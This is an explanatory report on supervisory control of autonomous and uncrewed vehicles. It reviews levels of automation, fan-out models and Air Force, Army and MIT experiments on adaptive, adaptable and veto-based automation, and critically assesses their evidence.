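# Supervisory control of autonomous vehicles through manual, playcalling and fully autonomous modes

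## What supervisory control is and what the three modes mean

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the moment-to-moment work. An airline pilot on autopilot works this way for most of a flight, as does someone at a console directing an uncrewed vehicle (an air, ground or sea vehicle with nobody aboard). Armed forces adopted the idea largely to save staff. In the 2000s, one uncrewed aircraft could occupy several people on the ground, and planners wanted one person to run several aircraft. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulator experiments in which one operator controlled one to twelve air vehicles, or one to eight ground vehicles, under various degrees of automation.

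Deciding how much to automate is hard because constant steering takes all of an operator's attention, but a drone that decides for itself may do the wrong thing when its operator is looking elsewhere. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has worked on control stations that let the operator choose how much of each task to delegate. The options range from flying manually, to calling "plays" by name, to letting the vehicles act without an order.

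### One gate, three modes

Suppose an operator has to keep watch on the gate of an air base and has a small drone with a camera.

In manual mode the operator flies the drone with stick and throttle, holds it in a circle around the gate and turns the camera by hand. Because the operator controls each movement, there is very little doubt about what the drone will do next, but the work leaves very little attention for a second drone.

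A play is a named, pre-defined task for one or more vehicles, which the operator can call as it stands or adjust in detail. The word comes from American football, where a short call sets a whole rehearsed movement going. Playcalling means choosing a play and a place and leaving the unstated details to the automation. Here the operator picks the play for watching a point and clicks on the gate. Software then selects a drone, a route, a height and a circle to fly. If the low sun would blind the camera from the west, the operator can fix the direction of approach and leave everything else alone. (The software that fills in the details has a design of its own, the playbook architecture.)

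In fully autonomous mode, the system chooses and carries out tasks itself while the operator monitors and may intervene. For example, when a fence sensor detects movement, the software sends the nearest free drone. The operator may first learn of this from a moving symbol on the map, but can still call the drone back.

These are graded control modes if the operator can switch between them during a mission. Say a van stops at the gate while the play is running. The operator takes manual control of the camera for half a minute to read the number plate, then gives it back, and the drone keeps circling throughout. AFRL's FLEX-IT prototype let operators switch between modes this way from a single control station.

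Many writers use "autonomous" in a stricter sense than this report does. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the service's chief scientist, reserves "full autonomy" for systems that a person can neither guide nor stop. Its example is the ground-collision system on the F-16, which takes control at the last possible instant, pulls the aircraft away from the ground and hands control back with the wings level. *Autonomous Horizons* uses "supervisory control" for a system that does everything itself but lets a person set goals and intervene. By that definition, the drone at the gate is under supervisory control even when it sends itself. In what follows, "fully autonomous mode" always leaves the operator a way to intervene, and "supervisory control" covers any arrangement in which the machine does the moment-to-moment work.

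### What a supervisor does

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did more than anyone to define the field, gives the supervisor five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) sets them out in the order in which they usually occur. The operator plans the task before switching the automation on, instructs the machine, monitors it while it works, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result to plan better next time. At the gate, planning includes deciding that the gate matters more than the car park, and learning includes finding out that the standard circle puts a hangar between the camera and the road. A badly planned or badly instructed task needs more monitoring and intervention, so saving time at the start tends to create more work later.

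The early cases came from undersea work, where divers were reaching their limits and fully autonomous robots did not exist. At MIT in the late 1970s, the operator of an experimental manipulator arm could store the steps for taking a nut off a bolt, run them with one button, and take back control immediately by pulling the control stick. The arm already had a manual mode and a stored task that the operator could call, with an easy way to switch between them.

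### Ten levels, four functions

Sheridan and William Verplank also drew up the field's best-known scale, which ranks levels of automation by how much of a given task the machine does, from offering no help to acting without human approval. The version below follows Chen and colleagues' wording.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
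| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it "decides" to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the operator |

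Two of these levels have names that recur throughout the research. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, place consent at level 5 and exception at level 6. The two have opposite results when the operator doesn't respond. For example, if the operator is too busy to answer the message "send drone 2 to the gate?", a consent system leaves the drone on the ground and an exception system launches it.

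A single number on the ten-step ladder doesn't show which parts of the work are automated, however. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different level. At the gate, the camera might follow movement by itself (gathering, high), software might mark which moving shapes are people (analysis, high), the operator might choose whether to send a second drone (deciding, low), and the autopilot might fly it there (acting, high). Playcalling is much like this, so it has no single place on the ladder. The operator decides what to do and where, and the automation makes many smaller decisions to carry that out. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" for the function that the automation supports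 and "level" for the division of control within it. It also traces many of automation's bad outcomes to designers who fix both in advance.

According to the U.S. Air Force report, people have less trouble keeping track of a situation when automation gathers information or carries out tasks than when it generates options or picks the best one, especially if the automation is imperfect. Cummings and Mitchell describe control of an uncrewed aircraft as nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in the air, the next steers it along a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, with a check on the system's health running alongside. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. An operator who has to fly the aircraft has little capacity left for the mission, so running several vehicles requires full automation of the innermost loop. It therefore means little to describe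 a system as having "level 5 automation" without saying which loop that level applies to.

Not everyone thinks levels of automation are worth keeping. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms face. That seems a fair warning about using levels to predict what operators will do. The scale is still useful for describing what an interface does, and experiments in this field use it constantly.

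Automation is adaptable when the operator sets its level and adaptive when the system changes the level by itself, such as when the operator's performance drops. For example, a station might take over the camera at the gate after the operator leaves three messages unanswered. Writers do not keep the two terms strictly separate. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* puts both under "adaptive" and treats the authority to switch automation on as something a designer can vary. The distinction matters because choosing a level takes attention, often when the operator has least to spare, while a level that changes by itself is one more thing to keep track of.

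### How a supervisor loses track

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These three levels come from the usual definition, by Mica Endsley, who was the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* appeared. The operator at the gate might know that the drone is turning north, that it is leaving the gate because its battery is low, and that nobody will be watching the gate in two minutes.

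Automation tends to reduce this knowledge. The Air Force report gives three reasons: displays give too little feedback, people watch passively, and people monitor poorly, with attention slipping after as little as 30 minutes. The operator is then "out of the loop" and slow to notice and diagnose problems. Cummings and Mitchell point out in their capacity paper that awareness can fall under heavy load, when tasks compete for attention, and also under light load, from boredom.

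A mode error occurs when an operator makes a mistake because they believe the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in. An operator who thinks a drone is waiting for consent when it is counting down to a launch will do nothing, and the launch will go ahead. The Air Force report notes that even highly trained pilots do not fully understand every mode of their flight-guidance systems. A control station that offers several modes for each of several vehicles creates more chances for such mistakes. This is the standing objection to graded control and a reason to examine closely how each interface displays the current mode.

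Complacency is checking automation too little because it has usually been right. Parasuraman and Riley class it with misuse, their word for relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people supervised a simulated system with an aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. The aid improved their work overall, but about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis when it gave one. People who had worked with the most automated version also did worse when they had to return to manual control, which matters for any scheme that relies on the operator to take over manually when the automation fails.

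### Directability

Directability is how readily an operator can change what an autonomous system is doing or about to do. Being allowed to intervene is of limited use if intervening is slow or clumsy, or if the operator cannot tell what needs changing. In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues listed directability among ten challenges for making automation a team player, meaning that people should be able to direct the machine. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines it more broadly as the ability to direct others' behaviour and to be directed in turn. This includes explicit orders, as well as suggestions and warnings that can be expected to alter what the other party does.

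Johnson and colleagues start by criticizing how designers usually approach supervisory control, in which people hand tasks to machines and then monitor them, as if the tasks were separate. They argue that how well a person or a machine suits a task changes with the situation, and that many tasks need both at once. Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the person now has to tell it where to go. Similarly, an operator who delegates to a drone no longer has to steer it, but needs a way to redirect it while it steers itself.

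Besides directability, coactive design requires observability and predictability. Observability means that the machine makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its information about the task and surroundings, visible to its partners. Predictability means that its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when planning their own. An operator who lacks either cannot direct the machine well. If the drone at the gate swings away and the display does not show why, the operator does not know whether to send it back, replace it because its battery is low, or cancel another play that has taken control of it. Predictability matters because a correction takes time to enter and take effect, so it has to suit what the drone will be doing several seconds later.

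Johnson and colleagues find all three needs in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of scientists who worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out its commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They were also puzzled about why it made certain decisions. The science team "couldn't exert authority" over actions that only the robot could perform. Because the team had no directability to compare with, the study shows these problems more clearly than it shows how to solve them.

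Johnson and colleagues ask designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the joint work needs. A display that shows everything about seven drones can make the one fact that matters hard to find. Some help can also be optional. In a system built by Terrence Fong, a robot asked a person questions such as "Can I drive through?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time, so the person could improve its driving without making it stop and wait.

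### How many vehicles one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can handle at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed it as a measure of how much of a person's attention a robot demands. The formula uses two averages. Neglect time (NT), which they used to measure a robot's autonomy, is how long a vehicle performs acceptably when the operator leaves it alone. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that standard.

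Each vehicle goes through a cycle: NT seconds alone, then IT seconds with the operator. In one cycle of NT + IT seconds the operator can therefore fit in

vehicles = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a drone can watch a gate for 120 seconds before it needs a decision, and each decision takes 20 seconds, one operator can handle 120/20 + 1 = 7 drones. While the first drone operates on its own for 120 seconds, the operator serves the six others for 20 seconds each, then returns to the first just as it needs another decision.

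Seven drones at 20 seconds each fill the whole 140-second cycle, so the operator is busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the same cycle, five drones would already keep the operator busy 71% of the time.

Nor does the operator always arrive on time. Cummings and Mitchell add a waiting time, WT, during which a vehicle needs help and does not get it. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is dealing with another one. Or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything, which can last from seconds to minutes. (They also count the time a vehicle waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but fold that into IT.) The formula becomes

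vehicles = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Adding 20 seconds of waiting lowers the limit from seven drones to 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4. Waiting goes in the denominator because the formula treats it as operator time that a vehicle uses without benefit. That is reasonable when the operator has failed to notice the drone. But when drone 2 waits because the operator is working on drone 1, the formula counts the same seconds twice, since they are already part of drone 1's interaction time. The revised figure is therefore cautious for queues, and Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more conservative upper limit, not a forecast.

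Both formulas rest on assumptions that real missions often break:

- The vehicles are identical, and so are their tasks.
- The vehicles are independent, so that helping one neither helps nor hinders another.
- The operator deals with one vehicle at a time.
- NT, IT and WT are steady averages, and there is a clear threshold below which performance is unacceptable.

Playcalling fits the third of these assumptions least. A single call that sends three drones to three gates is one interaction for three vehicles, which the formula can't represent. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, keeps the one-at-a-time assumption but replaces the averages with probabilities for how a vehicle's state changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to switch, and which vehicle the operator picks next. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found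 that vehicles wait longer when the operator is busier, so a waiting time measured with four drones is probably too short for seven.

Researchers disagree about whether the simple formula overestimates or underestimates how many robots one operator can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* derives a maximum team size mathematically, checks it in simulation, and finds it always equal to or higher than fan-out. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, ran a study with people and found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate the number of robots. The results need not conflict, because the scheduling work calculates what a well-organised operator could manage and the later study measures what people achieve. Perkins and colleagues attribute the gap to neglect time, which mixes how long the robot can manage alone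 with how long the person believes it can. If the drone can manage alone for 120 seconds but a wary operator checks it after 60, the simple formula gives 60/20 + 1 = 4, and a better drone will not raise that number until the operator trusts it for longer. Fan-out therefore depends partly on observability, because an operator who can see that a drone is working well has less reason to check it early.

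### How experimenters measure success

The experiments on these interfaces mostly report the same handful of measures, and each leaves something out.

Task accuracy is the share of targets found, questions answered or vehicles correctly sent, and it measures the operator and the automation together. An operator who approves everything will score perfectly as long as the automation is right, so accuracy shows complacency only when the automation makes a mistake. Response time measured from when the operator selects a vehicle leaves out the time before the operator noticed it, and a quick answer may be wrong.

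The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a run, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, with or without weights. Because the operator rates the whole run from memory, ten frantic seconds in a quiet half-hour may barely affect the score. A low score is not always a good sign, since an operator who has stopped paying attention may also report an easy time. Percent busy time requires no questionnaire and measures the share of time the operator spent working, but it does not distinguish between kinds of work.

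Awareness probes are questions about the situation. In one common method, the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks where each vehicle is, what it is doing and where it will be shortly. This interrupts the task, and it can underrate an operator who does not remember a fact but knows where to look for it. Cummings and Mitchell instead sent their questions as chat messages from a commander, which is closer to real military practice. Slow answers to these messages can reflect either poor awareness or a heavy workload, and the two are hard to separate.

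Usability ratings measure whether people found the interface easy to learn and would want to use it. They are easy to collect and are often the most favourable results in a paper. But people can like a system that leaves them unaware of what their vehicles are doing, and ratings given after an hour with a new interface are weak evidence of how an operator will use it after months of shifts in which nothing went wrong.

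## The Air Force experiments on who should set the level of automation

The level of automation for each task can be set by the designer in advance, by the operator during the mission, or by software that responds to how the operator is doing. AFRL compared these arrangements on a simulator called ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), in which one person supervises several drones. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes the original design, which had separate levels for four of the operator's tasks: dividing targets among the drones, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. An experimenter could, for example, automate route planning and leave image analysis to the operator.

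Miller's (2013) master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, describes a 15-minute run in which the operator handled overlapping tasks that were each easy alone. Thirty images arrived, and the operator had 20 seconds to count the green diamonds among the circles, squares and triangles in each. New targets came in five times, and the operator assigned them to drones and approved new routes. A red aircraft appeared on the map 17 times and a warning light turned yellow 17 times, and the operator had ten seconds to click in response to each. A simulated commander also asked questions by chat.

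The image task had three levels. At the low level, the operator chose among eight possible counts without help. At the medium level, which is management by consent, the software highlighted its answer, but nothing happened until the operator selected a count. At the high level, which is management by exception, the operator saw only the software's answer and could accept or reject it. If the operator did neither before the 20 seconds ran out, the answer was accepted automatically.

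### When help takes longer to use

Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarise the first ALOA experiment and the studies that followed in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. In the first experiment, people planned routes for one drone or three, at three levels of automation. Routing took longer when automation was high, because people spent time checking an aid that was sometimes wrong. In terms of the fan-out formula, more automation lengthened the interaction time. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that the interface has to show the reasons for what the automation does and let the operator work with it efficiently, especially at high levels of automation.

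They describe this experiment as a check that the simulator worked, and give no sample size for it. They give participant numbers for only two of the ALOA experiments and effect sizes for none, so most of these results show the direction of an effect but not its size.

### Two tasks at different levels

The next experiment involved two tasks that operators do in sequence: assigning new targets to drones, then re-routing the drones to reach them. The experimenters set each task to either a low level of automation, where the operator made more selections by hand, or a high level, where the software did many of the steps. The levels were similar in two of the four combinations and mixed in the other two. Operators finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar. High automation on both tasks also seems to have left them more time for the images.

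Participants had reported a fairly light workload, so the team repeated the experiment with harder, more frequent tasks. Performance was again better with similar levels of automation than with mixed levels, this time on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors. For example, an operator whose software has just assigned all the targets may expect it to pick the routes as well, when the router is waiting for the operator. Their explanation is reasonable, but the effort of switching between two procedures could also slow operators under mixed levels, even when they know which mode each task is in.

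The second version also varied how often the router was right. At the high level of automation, people became complacent and, for instance, missed a router error that followed a run of reliable trials. When they did more of the routing themselves, the router's reliability made less difference. Another repeat of the experiment made both aids unreliable to varying degrees and required people to inspect each route on the map, not just confirm its parameters as before. The level of automation on one task still affected performance on others.

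People checked the router too much in one experiment and too little in another. Both problems arise when the software does the work and the operator only checks it. An operator who has seen ten good routes in a row has little basis for deciding how carefully to check the eleventh.

The finding about mixed levels is a problem for adjusting automation task by task. Raising the level of one task to relieve a busy operator, or lowering it to keep a bored one alert, creates the kind of mixture that slowed people down. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that the resulting confusion could cancel the benefit, and point out that nobody knows what makes two levels "the same" across different tasks. A router that offers three routes and an allocation aid that offers three assignments may be on the same step of the ten-step ladder but seem different to the person using them.

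### Letting performance set the level

AFRL then tried adaptive automation, with the aim of withdrawing help once the operator had caught up and before they stopped paying attention. The level changed only for the image task, but the software monitored five types of task to decide when to change it. Miller describes the rule that the later studies used:

1. The software times each completed task and compares it with an expected window three seconds wide, based on earlier trials. For an image the window is 10 to 13 seconds, and for re-routing it is 33 to 36.
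2. A task that takes longer than its window scores +1, one that takes less scores −1, and one inside the window scores 0.
3. The software adds the score to a running tally that starts at 2. If the tally reaches 5, the image task moves up a level. If it reaches 0, the task moves down a level. After either change the tally returns to 2.

Suppose the image task is at its low level. The operator spends 15 seconds on an image (tally 3), 40 seconds on a re-routing (tally 4), 12 seconds on the next image (tally still 4) and 16 seconds on the one after that (tally 5). The software then starts highlighting its answers. If the operator then finishes two images in under ten seconds each, the tally drops from 2 to 0 and the highlighting stops.

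In the first adaptive experiment, people did better on the images and on other tasks than with a constant level of automation. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt it reduced their workload. But the level went up more often than it came down, so people spent much of their time at the high level, where complacency is most likely. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to people performing better with more help, which made it harder to meet the threshold for reducing it. This explanation is odd, because the rule lowers the level when performance is good.

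A more likely cause may be that the rule was based on speed and ignored accuracy. In Miller's later data, accuracy on the images rose from 62% at the low level to 86% at the high level, while the average time per image stayed at about 12 seconds. An aid that makes people more accurate but no faster would not trigger a time-based rule to withdraw it.

To fix this, the team made the thresholds asymmetric, so that the level of automation came down more easily than it went up. In the version above, it takes a net three slow tasks to raise the level but only two fast ones to lower it. People then spent more time at lower levels and were still faster and more accurate on the images than with a constant level.

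Another weakness of the rule was that it counted clearing a warning light, which takes a single click, as much as handling a difficult image. One participant exploited this by clearing the lights quickly and neglecting the images, which kept the level of automation low and made the participant appear to be doing well.

### Does it matter what triggers the change?

These experiments compared a level of automation that changed with one that stayed the same, so people might have done better simply because any change kept them alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* with 24 people in two groups. For one group, the automation level of the image task changed with performance under the asymmetric rule. For the other, it changed after set amounts of time, at a frequency taken from an earlier adaptive study. The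 two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

This removes much of the support for the claim that automation should respond to performance. The earlier results still show that changing the level of automation can work better than keeping it constant, but not that the changes need to come when the operator is struggling. Timing may still matter, because a study of 24 people split between two groups could easily miss a moderate difference. The performance-based group also had significantly more changes, so the groups differed in both the number of changes and their cause. Ruff and colleagues recommend a "yoked" follow-up, in which each person in the control group gets the same sequence of changes that a partner's performance produced.

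Miller's own experiment also gives reason to doubt that the trigger matters much. It compared the original rule above with one that weighted tasks by priority and frequency, partly to stop people from gaming the system with warning lights. Under the weighted rule, a slow response to a red aircraft counted five times as much as a slow response to a light, and a slow re-routing six times as much. One such lapse could raise the level. Among 32 people, the weighted rule changed the level about 1.7 to 2 times as often, but accuracy on the images was 69% with it and 68% under the original rule. Neither response times on the images nor workload ratings differed significantly. People reported being less surprised by the automation under the weighted rule, but the other 10 questions asked after each run showed no significant difference.

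The software's answer was right for 80% of the images. People at the medium level of automation scored 72% for accuracy, less than if they had accepted every answer. At the high level they scored 86%, but part of this improvement came from images nobody looked at, which received the software's answer at the high level but counted as misses at the other levels.

Participants under both rules complained that help came too late. They wanted the software to detect when several images were about to arrive and raise the level of automation before they fell behind. Miller suggests a hybrid that weighs the operator's current workload against the limits of their performance, and notes that simply counting the images in the queue might have made the rule more responsive. In later AFRL work, *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation* (Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues, 2021) compared an algorithm that monitored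 two types of task with one that monitored six, and concluded that the choice of levels is important in such schemes.

### Letting the operator set the level

AFRL also directly compared adaptive and adaptable automation, with the same people working under both. In some runs the software changed the image task's level of automation according to performance, and in others the operator could change it at any time through an on-screen window.

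When people set the level of automation themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes on the display but slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that deciding how much to delegate keeps an operator alert to unexpected events but takes time. At the air-base gate, missing an intruder would matter more than taking another second over a photograph, which favours letting the operator set the level. For a backlog of routine images, speed could matter more. Both differences were small, so neither is a strong reason to choose one design over the other.

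It is more troubling that highly extraverted participants tended to choose the high level, at which the software acted on its answer unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants tended to choose the medium level, which required their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation "very strong". The argument for adaptable automation is that the operator knows what the situation needs. If the choice reflects temperament instead, two people at identical stations could choose different levels, and when both were too busy to respond, the software would act for one and not for the other.

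Selecting operators on this basis would be unwise. Ruff and Calhoun do not say how many people took part in the comparison. In another ALOA experiment, all five of the personality traits measured were related to at least one outcome, but with only 12 people and so many possible relationships, some would probably appear by chance. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, used ALOA with 131 students and found that temporary distress predicted performance, at least on the more demanding work, but personality did not. Everyone in that experiment worked under management by consent, so it did not test which level people prefer.

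*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) also provides direct evidence against letting operators choose their level of automation. Participants had to detect visual and auditory targets, and those who worked at a level set in advance performed better than those who could choose among four levels. People with poorer control of their attention tended to choose more automation, which suggests that the choices were not arbitrary. However, watching for targets is simpler than supervising several drones, where conditions change more and a fixed level has more chances to be wrong.

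The best argument for adaptive control is that operators may not notice when they need help. Miller cites research showing that people find it hard to judge their own accuracy and tend to overestimate it. Wohleber et al. had students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with only about two tasks a minute. On the harder of the two image tasks, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, accuracy fell over time, especially in the group whose aid was right only 60% of the time rather than about 87%. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on the aid more, but on this task they agreed with it less over time. People in that state may not ask for more automation when they need it. Software could in principle detect the decline, but only if it measured accuracy, which ALOA's trigger did not. Session length also matters, and Miller's participants worked in runs of only 15 minutes.

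### The Army's test of adaptive help

The most favourable numbers for adaptive automation come from research that the US Army funded. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had 16 people each supervise one drone and one ground robot in a series of five-minute simulated missions. The participants identified targets from the drone, told the robot what to do when it stopped, and listened for their call sign on the radio. They also pressed a key when they noticed that an icon on the map had moved without warning. In a preliminary experiment, people noticed only 13% of the moves that coincided with a flashing signal from the robot, and only 35% of the others.

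Each person worked under three conditions. In the manual condition they had no help. In the static condition, an aid that identified the drone's targets came on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software checked at the same halfway point how many of the first four icon moves the person had noticed, and switched on the aid only if the score was below 50%. The results for the second half of the mission, with one workload rating for the whole of it, were:

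| Measure | Manual | Static aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Either form of help was far better than none. The adaptive aid also did better than the static one on noticing icon moves and on workload, but the difference on the awareness questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues give the improvement in noticing icon moves, from static to adaptive, as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The improvement calculated from the scores is about 35%.

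Adaptation probably did not produce this improvement, because the adaptive aid hardly ever adapted. Under high workload it came on for everyone. Under low workload it stayed off for three people the first time they did the mission and for one person the second time. In the other 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, people got the same aid at the same moment as in the static condition, so tailoring help to the individual cannot explain why the aid worked so much better in those missions. The cause may have been chance or some unintended difference between the conditions. Either way, the experiment is much better evidence for the aid than for switching it on adaptively.

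Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that adaptive help evens out performance. In the low-workload missions, the 13 people who got the aid started behind the three who did not, but caught up by the end. Some of that improvement would have happened without the aid, because a score based on four events depends heavily on luck, and people selected for a bad first half tend to do better in the second. Still, the three without the aid did no worse than those who had it, as a designer would hope from a system that helps only when necessary, though three people are too few to establish this.

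### Software that asks before taking over

A middle course is for the software to propose a change of level and the operator to decide, which applies management by consent to the level itself. The drawback is that considering each suggestion is an extra task. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* notes this drawback in comparing changes that a computer suggests with changes that it imposes. The researchers expected imposed changes to suit the automation of analysis and decisions, and suggested changes to suit the automation of information gathering and actions.

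Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, built a flight simulator called STAR-SKY to study who should set the level of automation. The team includes researchers from the defence company Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and AFRL. Participants fly a simulated Rafale fighter, strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace. In the reference condition, they fly without help. In the "manual" condition, they can switch on a simple autopilot, which this report would call adaptable automation. In the "dynamic" condition, an AI system recommends that it take over, and the participant accepts or refuses. STAR-SKY also has an automatic mode, in which the AI takes control when preset criteria are met, but the pilot study did not include it.

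Average mission performance was 64% in the reference condition, 81% with the autopilot and 89% with the AI's recommendations. Across the same conditions, the share of strikes that participants missed fell from 33% to 12.5% to 8%, and their workload ratings fell from 14.4 to 13.4 to 12.6 out of 20. Paul and colleagues conclude that dynamic allocation can improve performance and reduce mental demand.

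The step from no help to an autopilot accounts for most of the improvement in performance. Only the smaller step from autopilot to AI bears on who should set the level of automation, and Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. They list the six flights as reference, manual and dynamic, then the same three again. If participants flew them in that order, they always had more practice by the time they reached the dynamic condition. The AI could also take the aircraft to its next objective, while the autopilot handled only altitude and heading. A clearer test would vary the order of the conditions and use the same autopilot in both, changing only whether the pilot or the software proposes switching it on.

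## When the machine acts unless stopped: an MIT experiment and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the ALOA experiments, an operator who let the veto period run out risked a miscounted diamond. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) gave people a veto over simulated armed drones at MIT. The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries had a similar mode in Iraq in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

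### Four armed drones and a timetable

Each of the 12 participants supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were Air Force officers or members of a reserve-officer training programme, and all 12 trained for at least 90 minutes. The drones flew their own routes. An air tasking order, the document that matches aircraft to targets and times, listed 19 targets for each half-hour session. Every target had a ten-second window for arming the weapon, then a 20-second window for firing it. If nobody fired in time, the drone circled over the target until the operator sent it on.

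Following the timetable was manageable until it changed. Participants did one session with seven changes and one with 13, some less than a minute apart. For example, a new threat might appear on a drone's route, or headquarters might take a target off the list because another mission would deal with it.

Three people worked at each of four levels of decision support:

| Name in the experiment | Step on the ten-step scale | What the operator had |
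|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline for each drone |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and advice on which deadlines to postpone |
| Super active | 6 | The timeline, with software that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed |

At the first three levels, the operator armed and fired each weapon by hand. The drones flew themselves even at the "manual" level, so it is not what this report calls manual mode. At the super active level, which is management by exception, a countdown box appeared up to 30 seconds before the system armed or fired each weapon, and the operator could use it to cancel the action.

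None of the automation levels had the software propose firing and wait for the operator's approval. Cummings and Mitchell liken the active level to management by consent, but the software's advice at that level covered deadlines, not weapon release. The experiment therefore compared letting operators veto a release with having them fire manually, but not with requiring their consent.

### What the veto gained and what it cost

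Participants were scored on destroying targets and checking the damage, and they scored highest under management by exception. In the busier session, they did significantly better with it than at the active level, but not significantly better than at the manual or passive levels. The overall effect of automation level fell just short of significance (p = 0.076). Drones also spent less time waiting for attention under management by exception, partly because a drone that fires by itself does not have to wait for someone to press the button.

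The scoring also favoured speed over caution. The penalty for destroying a target that was no longer on the list was 45 points, about the value of an average target. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing the right one.

Their summary reports that management by exception led to more cases in which a drone "erroneously destroyed a friendly target". They were counting strikes on targets that headquarters had already withdrawn in a red chat message with an audible alert. The whole experiment had eight such strikes, seven of them in the busier sessions. People at the manual level made the most, and those with the veto made more than people at the passive and active levels, but the differences between levels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). The three people with the veto had nominally 15 chances to make this mistake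 and cancelled correctly 13 times. They therefore probably made two or three of the eight strikes, too few to estimate how risky a veto is.

Mitchell and colleagues think that people with the veto became complacent, as some ALOA participants did, and this explanation is still worth taking seriously. The people with the veto readily changed routes when orders changed, but seemed to regard arming and firing as the computer's job. They understood the current situation best but were no better than anyone else at anticipating what would happen next, which matters because a veto is useful only before the computer acts. They were also as slow to answer chat questions as people at the manual level, which suggests that keeping up with the software took effort.

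People at the manual level, who fired by hand, also made the error. They developed a regular pattern of scanning the table and the map, which helped them cope with the work. Mitchell and colleagues suspect the pattern became so automatic that people fired on withdrawn targets while trying to keep it up.

At every level, most of the drones' waiting time came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, and operators whose drones waited longer for this reason scored much lower (r = −0.89). Mitchell and colleagues infer that there will always be a limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. The participants had about two hours' practice, so experienced operators might reach a higher limit.

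### Why the predictions made things worse

The active level should have been the most helpful, because it warned operators before several drones needed attention at once. The software searched the next 15 minutes for these busy periods, highlighted them on the timeline and suggested a deadline to postpone. The operator could then ask headquarters for a delay. Headquarters was almost certain to grant a request made 15 minutes ahead but would never grant one made at the last moment.

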